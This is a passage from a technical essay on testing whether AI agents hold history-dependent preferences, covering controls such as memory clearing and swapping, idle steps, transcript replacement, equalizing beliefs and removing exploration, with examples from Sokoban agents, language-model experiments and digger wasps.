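Any of these could make the robot act differently after the hall than after the yard, but only the goal would be evidence of a history-dependent preference.

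### Clearing the memory

The simplest control is to clear the agent's memory at the target state, just before offering the choice. For a recurrent network, the tester resets h to its value at the start of an episode, often all zeros. For a language model, the tester starts a new conversation. If the routes still lead to different choices, something other than memory caused the difference. The two states probably weren't the same, perhaps because the yard had damaged a wheel.

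If clearing an agent's memory removes the difference, the difference depended on memory, but it may not have come from a preference. Without its memory, the promise robot leaves the customer's box on the shelf whichever way it came, because it no longer has a record of the box crossing the yard. The delivery robot stops to check the shelves whichever way it came, because it no longer has a record of which one is free. Both differences disappear, but only the promise robot's came from a preference.

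Clearing an agent's memory also doesn't show that it has no history-dependent preference. The promise robot may care about promises as much as before but not know that anyone has broken one.

### Swapping memories between routes

The tester can learn more by saving the memory at the end of each route and giving it to a robot that took the other one. This makes a two-by-two design, with the route taken in the rows and the memory received in the columns. For the promise robot, the share of runs in which it takes the box back might be:

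| Route taken | Memory from the hall | Memory from the yard |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 2% | 96% |
| Yard | 4% | 98% |

Changing the memory raises the share by 94 percentage points in both rows, while changing the route raises it by only 2 points in both columns, so the robot is responding almost entirely to its memory. If the large difference had been between the rows instead, the tester would need to look for something that the yard did to the robot or the box. If the robot took the box back only when both its route and its memory were from the yard, the behavior would depend on the combination. For example, the memory might make the robot look for mud, which it finds only after actually crossing the yard.

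Robots whose memory matches their route should also receive a memory transplant, from another robot that took the same route. Otherwise only the robots with mismatched memories would have had transplants, and the tester could mistake damage from the transplant for an effect of the mismatch.

The delivery robot could produce the same table if the tester counted how often it stopped to check the shelves. A swap can transfer a fact between agents as easily as a goal. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, did this with agents that had to find their way around virtual houses while sensing only their own movement. After one agent had reached its target, they gave its memory to a second agent with the same task. The second agent did far better than it would have without the transplant, both going to the target and coming back. It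 also took shortcuts that skipped the first agent's detours. The transplant had given it something like a map and left its goal unchanged.

### Adding idle steps

An agent that is still working out what to do may need more time. The tester can hold it at the target state for a few steps, showing it the same observation each time and ignoring its actions. Agents from both routes should get the same number of these idle steps, and a comparison group should get none. If the difference between the routes shrinks with more idle steps, it probably came from unfinished computation.

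Idle steps also give an agent time to reconsider an old plan. An agent that sticks to its plan no matter how long it waits may be unable to revise it, or it may be resolute, like the recruit who decided beforehand to refuse all of the dean's offers.

This control only works if the environment doesn't change while the agent is idle. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) studies environments that advance at fixed intervals and substitute a default action, usually doing nothing, if the agent hasn't decided. The state of such an environment changes during idle steps, so the tester would have to pause the simulation.

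### Replacing the transcript

With a language model, the tester can replace the whole transcript with a short, neutral statement of the state, such as "The box is on the left shelf. The right shelf is empty. You have $20." The wording should be the same after every route. This removes old plans and half-finished reasoning but keeps what the model needs to act.

The tester can then add one sentence about the route, such as "The box came across the yard." If this sentence changes the choice, a leftover plan or calculation can't be the reason. The model's preferences may depend on how the box arrived, or the model may treat the sentence as evidence of something it can't see, such as damage inside the box.

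### Memories the agent has never had

Clearing or swapping an agent's memory can put it in a condition it never encountered in training. A robot that always starts work in room A has often had a blank memory there, but never in room B. If a tester clears its memory in room B, the robot might choose at random after either route, and the tester would wrongly conclude that removing the memory had removed a preference.

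*Reinforcement learning with world model* (2019) describes a remedy from recurrent network training called "burn-in", in which the network processes part of a recorded sequence before training resumes on the rest. This helps, possibly because a network with a bad starting memory often settles into a more typical one after some steps. A tester can likewise let the robot make a few standard movements in room B after clearing its memory, as long as the movements are the same for every route.

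A few steps of history may not be enough. Wijmans and colleagues reset their agents' memories to zero and let them process only their most recent observations. With one observation, the agents almost never reached the target, and performance kept improving up to about 1,000 observations. Agents trained from the start with a limit of 256 observations also did worse than those with no limit. This shows that the limited agents were missing information they needed, and that the unfamiliarity of the reset memories can't fully explain the result.

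Swapping only part of a memory is riskier than swapping all of it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, explain why with an example. Suppose two numbers in a network's memory, plotted as a point, always fall within a circle of radius r around the origin. One memory is at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). If we take the first number from one and the second from the other, we get (r, r). This point is √2 × r from the origin, outside the circle, so neither route could have produced this memory.

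Such a memory can be harmless if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network. But it can activate parts of the network that are normally inactive, which might happen to produce the behavior the tester predicted. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods of editing a network's activity all produce unnatural values, though they note that this alone doesn't make a method's conclusions wrong. It makes sense to swap whole memories where possible, and to check that the agent can still do something unrelated to the test, such as finding its charger.

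### The agent that walked in circles

A case from Sokoban shows that both tests can be misleading if the tester ignores memory. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible to finish. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a recurrent network on levels with four boxes. The network earned 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target. A penalty of 0.1 per step encouraged faster solutions.

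Even so, the trained agent sometimes walked in a circle, returning to the same square without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels. Each cycle lowered the agent's reward, and after it the agent chose a different move than it had the first time it was in that position. A careless tester could report both a preference for cycles and a history-dependent preference.

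Taufeeque and colleagues suggest instead that the agent walks in circles to get more time to compute its plan. Most of the cycles began in the first five steps of a level, when the plan was least complete and a bad push could still make the level unsolvable.

To read the agent's plan, they trained a *probe*, a simple program that uses the network's internal activity to predict which way the agent will later push a box from each square. They scored its predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted pushes that happen with the share of actual pushes that the probe predicts. On hard levels, the score was 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% at the same point in episodes where the agent wasn't in a cycle. It then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points outside them. The agent's plans were therefore worse than usual when it began to circle, and improved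 faster than usual while it did.

Idle steps gave stronger evidence. Making the agent wait six steps at the start of each level removed about 75% of the early cycles and raised its success rate by 4.7%. If the agent had preferred walking in circles, it would still have had a reason to do so after waiting.

They also made the agent wait, just as it was about to begin a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then matched the path it would have taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps, the length of the median solution to an ordinary training level. This is a path-reversal test that compares walking in a circle with waiting on the spot.

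The original agent had no action for standing still. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions that could stand still at a penalty of 0.05 to 0.1. The smaller the penalty, the more the agents waited instead of walking, while the total number of steps they spent on cycles and waiting stayed about the same. This result is less decisive, because an agent with a slight preference for walking in circles might also have switched to an action with a smaller penalty.

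### Why training allows costly thinking

A four-step circle lowers the agent's reward by 0.4, and finishing a level adds 10. Ignoring discounting, the circle is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points. The proof that state rewards rule out costly cycles assumes the agent is following its best plan, but this agent circles because it hasn't found a good plan yet.

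Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, analyze this kind of trade-off by adding "thought actions" to an MDP, which earn no reward and change nothing outside the agent. An optimal policy never uses them, because thinking for k steps before following a course of action worth V would yield only γᵏV, less than starting at once. But an agent that is still learning may act badly in one thought state and well in another, in which case it benefits from switching to the better one.

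Their example is a corridor with a goal at one end. The agent initially walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, an agent in the first state learns to switch to the second before walking. After four rounds, it walks straight to the goal when the goal is close but still switches first when the goal is far away. After ten, it never switches. The Sokoban agent shows a partly similar pattern, since the benefit of extra thinking time slowly declined on medium levels late in training but lasted on hard ones.

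Hanna and Corrado assume that no reward is negative, because otherwise an agent might think just to put off a penalty. The Sokoban agent can't be doing this when it walks in circles, since each step brings the same penalty as any other move.

### What the explanation leaves out

Some cycles don't give the agent useful thinking time. A quarter of the early ones remained after six idle steps, and Taufeeque and colleagues think that a small share are accidents. In a level they built with two equally good paths, the agent went three steps to the right, came back and went left. When they edited its internal activity to favor one path, it took that path without turning back, so the cycle seems to have come from an unresolved tie. The agent also tends to cycle until time runs out when it has made a level impossible to finish, perhaps because it has little left to gain.

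The researchers used another probe to try to detect from the network's activity whether the agent was in a cycle. It scored 31%, compared with 12.8% for a constant guess, and they conclude that the network probably doesn't represent being in a cycle. But the probe's score is more than double the constant guess's, so the network may represent it weakly.

A network with no memory, trained as a comparison, works out its plan from scratch at every step. Its plans didn't improve as it took more steps, so walking in circles gave it no advantage.

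### Later work on the Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, independently studied an agent of the same type. They also found plans in its recurrent state and could steer the agent by changing those plans. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, compared a two-layer network with a four-layer one in similar agents. The four-layer network had a more complete plan at first, but the two-layer network caught up within a few steps, and the two performed almost equally well. A choice offered at the first step might have made their preferences look different.

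Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied the original network again and found where it stores its plans. They cleared the stored plans at each step and let the network recompute those values from the previous observation alone, which kept its activity closer to its activity in training. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the parts of its memory that don't store plans reduced the share by only 10.5%. When they replaced the network's whole hidden state with average values, it solved no levels. Clearing this agent's memory would be a poor control, and might well cause another cycle.

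The researchers also found that the stored plans don't include the penalty for each step. The network tends to choose short paths because it extends each possible path a few squares at a time, and a short one usually connects a box to a target first. They used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. A route that gave one path a head start might have the same effect, and a tester would then see a reversal even if the agent didn't care about the past.

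Some newer agents can do more computation without moving. The one in *Looped Actor* (2026) varies the number of times it runs its network before each action, so it has less need to move in circles to gain computation time.

### Swapping a language model's reasoning

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) ran a two-by-two experiment on language models. The model has to move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked one. From time to time, a background program locks an unlocked file or unlocks a locked one. It announces which file it changed, but not whether the file is now locked. The model has to work this out from earlier events, all of which stay in its context.

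Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. In one set of pairs, the program then switched that file's lock once. The model wrote its reasoning for each history, and the researchers tried both pieces of reasoning with both histories. With Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the numbers of pairs in which it moved the file, out of 122, were:

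| The file now | Reasoning written for "locked" | Reasoning written for "unlocked" |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | 4 | 39 |
| Unlocked | 4 | 37 |

The model followed the reasoning it received, and the history had almost no effect. Its instructions were the same in all four cases, so the difference between the columns is not evidence of whether it had a preference for leaving locked files alone.

The plan in the reasoning seems to have affected the model's action more than the stated facts about the lock did. In pairs where the lock never changed, the model never moved the locked file after its own reasoning, but it did in 43 of 114 pairs after reasoning written for the unlocked version. When the researchers edited only the statements about the lock, the model's action changed in one pair.

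A second model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave a similar result when the lock never changed. It moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs after the reasoning was swapped. But when the program had switched the lock, the model moved the locked file in only 12 of 303 pairs with swapped reasoning, compared with 7 without the swap.

### Dots, tables and old notes

Mouseli and Moayedi also took 400 saved prompts for each model and varied what came just before its next command. They counted attempts to move or delete a file, and how many of those files were locked:

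| Before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots, as long as the model's reasoning | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Accurate table of files and locks | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The dots are the closest equivalent to idle steps, but they made almost no difference. Waiting helped the Sokoban agent because its network kept planning. To rule out unfinished computation in these language models, a tester would need to let them write out their reasoning.

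The table of files describes the state neutrally, but adding it changed how the models behaved. They attempted more than twice as many moves and deletions, and often moved files that the table listed as locked. The researchers added the table to the history without removing anything, so they didn't test replacing the transcript with the table. Still, the result shows that a correct description of the state can affect a model's choices in ways unrelated to the route.

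Old reasoning can also mislead a model. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B correctly noted that a file was unlocked, but a later announcement meant that it was now locked. When the model didn't reason again, it moved the file in 31 cases with its old notes in the context and in 10 without them. When it reasoned again with the notes still there, it moved the file in 21. A tester could therefore delete the earlier reasoning from each route, keep the record of events, and have the model reason again before it chooses.

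In the main experiment, where episodes lasted up to eight turns, deleting old reasoning did little harm. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in about 2% of attempts when it reasoned at every turn, whether or not it could still see its earlier reasoning, and in 23% when it never reasoned. In sixteen-turn episodes, keeping all earlier reasoning reduced violations from 4.6% to 1.7%, so deleting it may do more harm after a long route.

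### Can a summary replace the history?

Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, tested whether a language model can work from a summary alone. After each step, a short computer program updates the summary:

sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁)

Here φ is the program, s is the summary, o is the latest observation and a is the model's last action. The model sees only the summary and its instructions. The researchers used the same language model, in a separate role, to propose and revise programs, and favored those that kept the summary short without much loss of success.

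One environment was ALFWorld, a text-based household game. For the task of finding an object and putting it somewhere, the program records where the agent is, where it has looked, where the object is, what the agent is holding and which part of the task it has reached. The model succeeded in 96% of new episodes with this summary and 100% with the full history, and the summary shortened its input by 71%. Across ten kinds of tasks and three runs, the success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher with summaries (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 5.3).

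For two of the ten, the search found no compact summary. The summary was only 7% shorter than the full history when the model had to find and place two objects, and 5% longer in a set of science tasks about forces. In both cases, the program kept something close to a transcript of recent events. A tester may also struggle to write a short neutral statement for tasks like these.

Even a summary that preserves success may change behavior. Let J be the model's success rate with the full history and J′ its success rate with the summary. At each step, we can also measure how far the summary shifts the probabilities of the model's actions. If B is the expected total of these shifts over an episode, Chittepu and colleagues prove that

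J − J′ ≤ |J − J′| ≤ B.

If the summary never shifts the model's choices, B is 0 and success must be the same, but success can also stay the same when B is large. The researchers required only that success not fall much, because a task may have many good solutions.

A path-reversal test needs more than that. Suppose an agent always delivers its parcel, but uses the left door after one route and the right door after another. If a summary leaves out the route, the agent might use the left door every time. It would still deliver every parcel, but the summary would have erased the difference the test is meant to detect. Haskell's construction keeps the memory needed to represent the agent's preferences, because it merges histories only if the agent values every future plan equally after both. The search for a compact summary keeps only what the task requires, which may be much less.

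A tester can check a summary at the target state. With two options, the shift is the difference between the probability of choosing X with the transcript and with the summary. After an uneventful route, the two probabilities should be about equal. If the agent chooses X 60% of the time with the transcript and 80% with the summary, the summary itself is affecting the choice, and the tester should rewrite it before using it on the routes being tested.

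## Ruling out differences in belief

An agent that cares only about where it ends up may choose differently after two routes because it learned different things along each, as in the example of the delivery robot and the two shelves.

### A prize in a box

Suppose a box holds a prize worth 10 with probability 0.5 and is otherwise empty, and an agent can take either the box or a sure 6. One of the two routes to the box passes a sensor. Its light comes on 80% of the time when the prize is there and 20% of the time when it isn't. If the agent sees the light, the probability of a prize rises to

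0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

After seeing the light, the agent takes the box, because 0.8 × 10 = 8 is more than 6. After the other route it leaves the box, because 0.5 × 10 = 5 is less than 6. The choice reverses even though the box and the options are the same. If the tester tells the agent the reading after both routes, it takes the box both times.

The bonuses that rule out ties don't rule out a difference in belief. After the light, the agent switches to the sure 6 only if that option carries a bonus of more than 2. After the other route, it switches to the box only if the box carries a bonus of more than 1. A bonus of 0.5 on either option therefore doesn't change its choice. Swapping memories between routes doesn't help either, because the reading moves with the memory.

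*Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* (2025) notes that an agent can plan from its current belief alone. A state-based agent should therefore make the same choice after any two routes that leave it with the same belief, unless options are tied, even if it saw different things on the way. The tester needs to equalize only what the agent believes on arrival.

### Giving the agent the same information

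The most thorough control is to make the whole state visible, for example with a glass box. But this also removes the risk from the choice, so an agent whose attitude to risk depends on its past, as Machina thinks Anna's should, would have no risk to react to. The glass also shows only what is in the box. If the tester broke a promise on one route, the agent may still doubt that it will get to keep the prize.

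A less drastic control gives the agent equal information on both routes, either by telling it the reading each time or by covering the sensor. These two methods can give different results. We can call the agent described so far the learner and compare it with a collector, an agent that doesn't notice the light. Walking the sensor route makes the collector value the prize at 16 instead of 10. It still thinks the probability is 0.5, so the box is worth 8 to it after that route and 5 after the other, as it is for the learner.

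| Control | Learner: sensor route / other route | Collector: sensor route / other route |
|---|---|---|
| None, sure 6 | Box / sure 6 | Box / sure 6 |
| Told the reading, sure 6 | Box / box | Box / box |
| Told the reading, sure 10 | Sure 10 / sure 10 | Box / sure 10 |
| Sensor covered, sure 6 | Sure 6 / sure 6 | Box / sure 6 |

If the tester tells the collector the reading, the box is worth 12.8 to it after one route and 8 after the other. Both are more than 6, so the difference in its choices disappears, even though a change in taste caused it. A tester who stopped there would wrongly attribute the difference to belief. Covering the sensor avoids this mistake, as does finding the sure amount at which each agent switches.

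Telling an agent the reading can also create a difference in belief. An agent that has already seen the light may mistake the message for a second, independent reading, which would raise the probability to about 0.94. The tester should therefore say that the message reports the same reading. Even then, an agent may trust what it saw more than what someone tells it.

The route can be evidence too. If an agent suspects that the tester sends it past the sensor only when there is something to find, being sent that way gives it more reason to expect a find, even before any light comes on. The tester can remove the reason for this suspicion by announcing that a coin toss chose the route, provided that the agent believes the announcement, but the agent can still learn from what it observes along the way. With people, the announcement may also introduce a new error, the gambler's fallacy.

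### Asking for beliefs and decoding them

Just before the choice, the tester can ask the agent how likely the prize is. If it says 80% after one route and 50% after the other, the tester can check whether this difference is enough to explain its behavior. A change of 0.3 in the probability of a prize worth 10 should move the agent's switching point by 3. If the switching point moves by 7, the difference in belief does not explain the other 4.

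An agent asked for its probability may answer carelessly, or say whatever would justify a choice it has already made. The question may also change its choices by making it think harder, which the tester can detect by asking in only half the runs and comparing the choices. To encourage honest answers, the tester can offer a ticket that pays $10 if the prize is in the box, and use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method to find the most the agent would pay for it. A risk-neutral agent that thinks the probability is 0.8 should pay up to $8.

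It may be possible to read a neural network's belief directly from its internal activity. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) tested agents that learn the value of each action from a history of observations. It measured how much knowing the agents' internal activity reduces uncertainty about the correct belief (the mutual information between the two). The activity carried information about the correct belief, although nobody had trained the agents to report it.

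But a network can store information without using it for a given choice, so a tester who decodes a belief should also try changing it to see whether the choice changes. If the agent has learned a wrong model of the world, its belief may also differ from the one the tester computes with Bayes' rule. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) addresses this by assuming that a foraging animal acts as well as it can according to its own internal model, and inferring that model from its behavior. Under this assumption, however, a real history-dependent preference could be mistaken for an odd belief.

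### What a conversation tells a language model

For a language model, an earlier conversation is evidence about what the user wants. If a user turns down three expensive hotels and then asks the model to choose between a $20 restaurant and a $60 one, the model might pick the $20 one. If the user had chosen luxury hotels instead, it might pick the $60 one. The restaurants are the same in both cases, and the model's goal may also be the same, which is to choose what the user would like. In that case, only its belief about what the user would like has changed.

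Promises are hard to test for the same reason. If a model keeps a promise it made earlier in the conversation, it may care about promises, or it may have inferred that a user who asked for one still wants it kept.

One control is to end every conversation with the same full statement of what the user wants, such as "Choose the restaurant with the better food, whatever it costs." But a strong instruction could also override a preference that would otherwise have affected the choice, just as the collector's change in taste didn't show once it was told the reading. A second control is to have a different user make the last request. This fails if the model assumes that the two users are alike, as colleagues sharing an account might be.

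The tester can also start a new conversation and add only the conclusion the model might have drawn, such as "This user likes to save money." If this sentence has the same effect as the whole hotel conversation, a belief about the user is enough to explain the choice. The tester can also ask the model what it thinks the user wants, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the answer doesn't become part of the text the model reads before it chooses.

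### The digger wasps

Biologists met the same problem in the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus*. Females stock burrows with paralyzed katydids as food for their larvae. Sometimes two females stock the same burrow and fight over it until one flees. The winner keeps the burrow and all the katydids in it. Richard Dawkins recounts in *Constraints on Perfection* that he and Jane Brockmann found that each wasp seemed to fight for a time proportional to the number of katydids she had caught herself, not to the total in the burrow.

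This looked like the *Concorde fallacy*, valuing something by what one has already put into it. The name comes from the supersonic airliner, which supporters said had already cost too much to abandon. Both wasps were fighting over the same burrow, so the case resembles a path-reversal test in which the histories differ but the prize is the same.

Dawkins and Brockmann suggested that the wasps differ in what they know. A wasp may be unable to count the katydids in a burrow but able to keep track of how many she has caught. If she has caught three, she knows there are at least three. The wasp that has caught more then has the higher estimate and fights longer, although both wasps care only about the burrow's contents. A mathematical model by Alan Grafen predicted much the same behavior from wasps with this limited knowledge.

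Dawkins concedes that an explanation devised after the fact would be suspect as a test of whether animals behave optimally. But other observations of the same wasps also suggested that they can't assess a burrow's contents. Females of a related species that can, *Ammophila campestris*, feed larvae in several burrows at once and inspect each burrow every morning. When Gerard Baerends changed a burrow's contents before the inspection, the wasp adjusted that day's deliveries, but changes later in the day had no effect. Dawkins thinks that the ability to count may take considerable resources, and that *Sphex*, which stocks one burrow at a time, rarely needs it.

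Another explanation doesn't depend on what the wasps know. *Maternal Investment, Female Rivalry, and a Fallacy* (Fagerström, 1982) argues that an animal with a limited amount to invest in its lifetime should defend an investment more strongly the more it has put in, because it has less left to start again. *Parental investment decision rules and the Concorde fallacy* (Sargent and Gross, 1985) concludes that past investment and expected benefits are "necessarily confounded" whenever reproduction has a cost.

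Coleman and Gross (1991), in *Parental Investment Theory*, show how this undermines a typical experiment. Some birds start with two eggs and others with four, and partway through incubation the experimenter takes two eggs from each nest of four. The experimenter then uses a dummy predator to test how hard the parents defend the remaining eggs. Both groups now have two eggs, but the birds that started with four have put more effort into incubation. If those birds can expect to raise only four more young in their lives, while the others can expect six, the same two eggs are a larger part of their future, so they should defend the eggs harder even if they don't care about the past.

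The two explanations make different predictions about wasps that know how many katydids a burrow holds. In *How to Rescue the Concorde Fallacy*, Coleman and Gross reply to Jokela and Vuorisalo (1992) by imagining a burrow with five katydids, two from wasp A and three from wasp B. If Dawkins is right, both wasps should fight equally hard once they know there are five. Coleman and Gross think B should still fight harder, because she has less capacity left to catch more. Even this wouldn't be a history-dependent preference, because B's reduced capacity is part of her present condition, like a robot's worn wheel, and belongs in the state description.

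Sargent and Gross proposed an experimental design that varies past investment and expected benefits independently, emphasizing the value of the present brood relative to future reproduction. In the egg experiment, researchers might do this by giving extra food to the birds that had incubated four eggs until both groups had equal prospects. If those birds still defended their eggs harder, the physical toll of incubation could no longer explain it. However, it would be hard to tell when the two groups' prospects were equal.

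A male fish that drives a predator away from his young risks being eaten and losing all his future broods. Coleman and Gross also argue that, once the predator has gone, the energy he spent should affect how he cares for his young, but the danger he survived should not. This is separability, the opposite of Machina's view about risks already run. To test this prediction, an experimenter could compare him with a fish that swam just as hard without meeting a predator. But the first fish would also have learned that predators are nearby, so the two would again have different beliefs.

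### Splitting a memory into belief and taste

Haskell gives conditions under which an agent's memory can be divided into a part that holds beliefs and a part that holds tastes. He starts from the memory that remains after merging histories that make no difference to the agent's preferences, and follows it through two steps of evaluating a plan:

- The agent combines the values of all the possible futures into one number, for example by weighting each value by its probability.
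- It then combines that number with what it gets from consuming something now.

Two memories contain the same belief if they give the same result in the weighting step in every physical state and for every possible set of values. They contain the same taste if the same holds for the consumption step. These definitions require comparing a memory's effects in different physical states, so the same range of memories must be possible in every state. Haskell calls this condition *rectangularity*. His other condition, *exhaustiveness*, is that two memories with the same belief and the same taste must be the same memory. If both conditions hold, the belief and the taste together contain everything in the memory.

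In one of his examples, an agent learns which of several models of the world is right. Its memory is a probability for each model, which is pure belief. In another, a person's enjoyment depends on how far her consumption c exceeds a habit z, which is updated by the rule

new z = αz + (1 − α)c,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the habit changes. If she consumes 10, she enjoys it as an excess of 2 when she is used to 8, and as an excess of 6 when she is used to 4. This memory is pure taste, because it tells her nothing about what will happen.

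A third example doesn't separate belief from preference. The memory is an anxious person's probability of disaster, and the anxiety is also unpleasant in itself, so the same number enters both the forecast and the evaluation of outcomes. Haskell notes that such a person's behavior may reflect a pessimistic forecast or the unpleasantness of feeling anxious.

His use of "belief" is broader than the everyday one because it includes attitudes to risk. If a contestant on *Deal or No Deal* became more cautious after a loss but judged the odds as before, that could count as a change in belief. A tester interested only in probabilities would have to divide this part of the memory again. The split also depends on a choice about which memories in different physical states count as the same, and the agent's preferences don't always settle that choice.

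Even when beliefs and tastes are separate, they can affect each other over time. In another of Haskell's examples, optimism raises a person's aspirations. Similarly, someone who expects a pay rise might get used to expensive food. If she then learns there will be no rise, her forecast may match that of a colleague who never expected one, but she will still enjoy cheap food less. Equalizing information just before a choice doesn't undo the effect of earlier beliefs on tastes.

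### Choosing between unfinished trajectories

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) try to separate goals from beliefs by asking a person which of two short clips of a robot's behavior is better. Each clip stops before the task is finished.

In their example, the robot should reach a treasure quickly, and every step costs 1. Clip A shows one step to the left and clip B shows two steps in another direction. Going by the cost alone, A is better. But someone who thinks that the left side is a dead end will prefer B. Someone who thinks that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer A. Marklund and Van Roy therefore score each clip by its *bootstrapped return*,

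r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁) + V(s_T).

Here r is the reward for each step in the clip and represents the person's goal, and V is how well the person expects things to go from the last state onward. V may rest on false beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy assume that some reward function captures the person's preferences over complete futures, and that the person judges a clip by the future they imagine following it. They prove that if some r and V together reproduce all the person's choices between clips, then r also ranks complete futures as the person would.

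They tested the method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people who both wanted the robot in the top right corner. One wrongly believed the robot could pass through walls and come out on the other side. The method recovered the same goal from both sets of choices. With short clips that ended in different states, it needed roughly 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. It learned faster when all the clips ended in the same state, because V was then the same for both clips in a pair and canceled out.

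In a path-reversal test, the tester could therefore also ask an agent to compare the garden robot's routes across the paving and across the lawn. Both end in the same place, so under Marklund and Van Roy's model a preference for one route must come from the steps themselves.

However, the model assumes that V depends only on the last state, which is what a path-reversal test is meant to check. The polite robot can get 5 from the middle square after crossing the paving and 9 after crossing the lawn. To fit its preference for the lawn route, the model would need a spurious reward of 4 for walking on grass. Similarly, seeing the light raises what the learner can expect at the box from 6 to 8, so the model would need a spurious reward of 2 for walking past the sensor. Marklund and Van Roy mention beliefs that change during a clip as a possible extension.

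### When behavior can't separate them

Choices between the box and a sure amount show only how much the box is worth to the agent, which is the probability it assigns to the prize times the value it places on the prize. This comes to 8 for both the learner (0.8 × 10) and the collector (0.5 × 16). A tester who can't control the agent's information or offer other bets on the same box can't tell the two agents apart, no matter how many of these choices they record.

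Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer preferences from sequences of choices. In both fields, many reward functions can explain the same behavior, even when the agent's beliefs are known. Economists sometimes reduce this ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one option. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that removing all such ambiguity will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

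A ticket that pays money if the prize is in the box can separate the two agents, because its value doesn't depend on how much they want the prize. The learner would pay up to $8 for it after the sensor route and $5 after the other, while the collector would pay up to $5 after either. This works only if money is worth the same to the agent whichever route it took and whether or not the prize is in the box. A bet on rain can fail this condition, because someone who needs taxis when it rains might pay extra for a ticket that pays out in the rain, even if she thinks rain is no more likely than other people do. If every available payment has this problem, the tester can't separate belief from taste by choices alone and needs other evidence, such as what the agent says it believes or how it came to have its preferences.

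## Ruling out exploration, learning and random choice

An agent that has the same beliefs about its options after two routes may still choose differently because it is exploring, still learning, or choosing at random.

### How exploration imitates a preference

Designers of learning agents sometimes add a *novelty bonus*, an extra reward for going where the agent has rarely been. One simple version is 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to that place so far. The bonus is 1 after one visit and 0.5 after four.

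Suppose a robot can enter the left room, which gives a reward of 0.3, or the right room, which gives nothing. Without a bonus, it always goes left. With one, its choice depends on which room it passed through more often on the way:

| Earlier visits | Left room | Right room | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left 4, right 1 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Right |
| Left 1, right 4 | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | Left |

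Small prices rule out ties, but they don't rule this out. The robot favors the right room by 0.2 after the first route and the left room by 0.8 after the second, so a price of 0.1 changes neither choice.

The distinction between exploration and preference isn't always clear. Someone who orders a new dish every week because she enjoys novelty has a history-dependent preference. If she is only looking for a favorite dish, she is exploring, and she has no reason to try anything new on her last visit to the restaurant. A tester can therefore try to separate the two by announcing that a choice is the last one. However, a robot with a built-in bonus for visiting less familiar rooms will still go to one, because it gets the bonus whether or not it can use what it learns there. The tester then has to decide whether the bonus is part of the robot's preferences or a training aid that its designers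 would remove.

### Turning exploration off

The first control is to freeze the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before either route begins. If the agent keeps learning during the test, the two routes may change its weights differently, and the weights then act as a second memory. Freezing them only at the target state would preserve any difference the routes had already made.

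The next step is to turn off novelty bonuses and random actions. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) mentions several common sources of randomness. With *ε-greedy* exploration, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε. With *Boltzmann* exploration, it usually picks the actions that look best but sometimes picks others. *Sticky actions* sometimes repeat the agent's previous action in place of the one it just chose.

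Sticky actions are especially misleading in a path-reversal test. The garden robot's last move before its choice is up (towards the bell) if it crossed the paving and right (towards the charger) if it crossed the lawn. If 10% of actions stick, a robot that always prefers the charger will go to the bell 10% of the time after the paving but never after the lawn.

But removing all randomness can exaggerate a difference. Suppose an agent chooses X with probability 51% after one route and 49% after the other. If the tester makes it always take its most probable action, it will choose X every time after the first route and never after the second. Comparing the probabilities themselves is better when the tester can read them directly.

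If the bonus can't be turned off, the tester can equalize how often the agent has visited each of the two options. These counts may differ even if the agent has visited the target state equally often. The tester can also let the agent become very familiar with both options before repeating the test. After 100 visits to each room, three extra visits to one room change its bonus by only about 0.0015, far too little to outweigh a reward of 0.3. A difference that fades with familiarity probably came from exploration or learning, though some real preferences fade too. For example, a person who minds crossing a neighbor's lawn the first time may not mind by the hundredth.

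### Exploration that survives frozen weights

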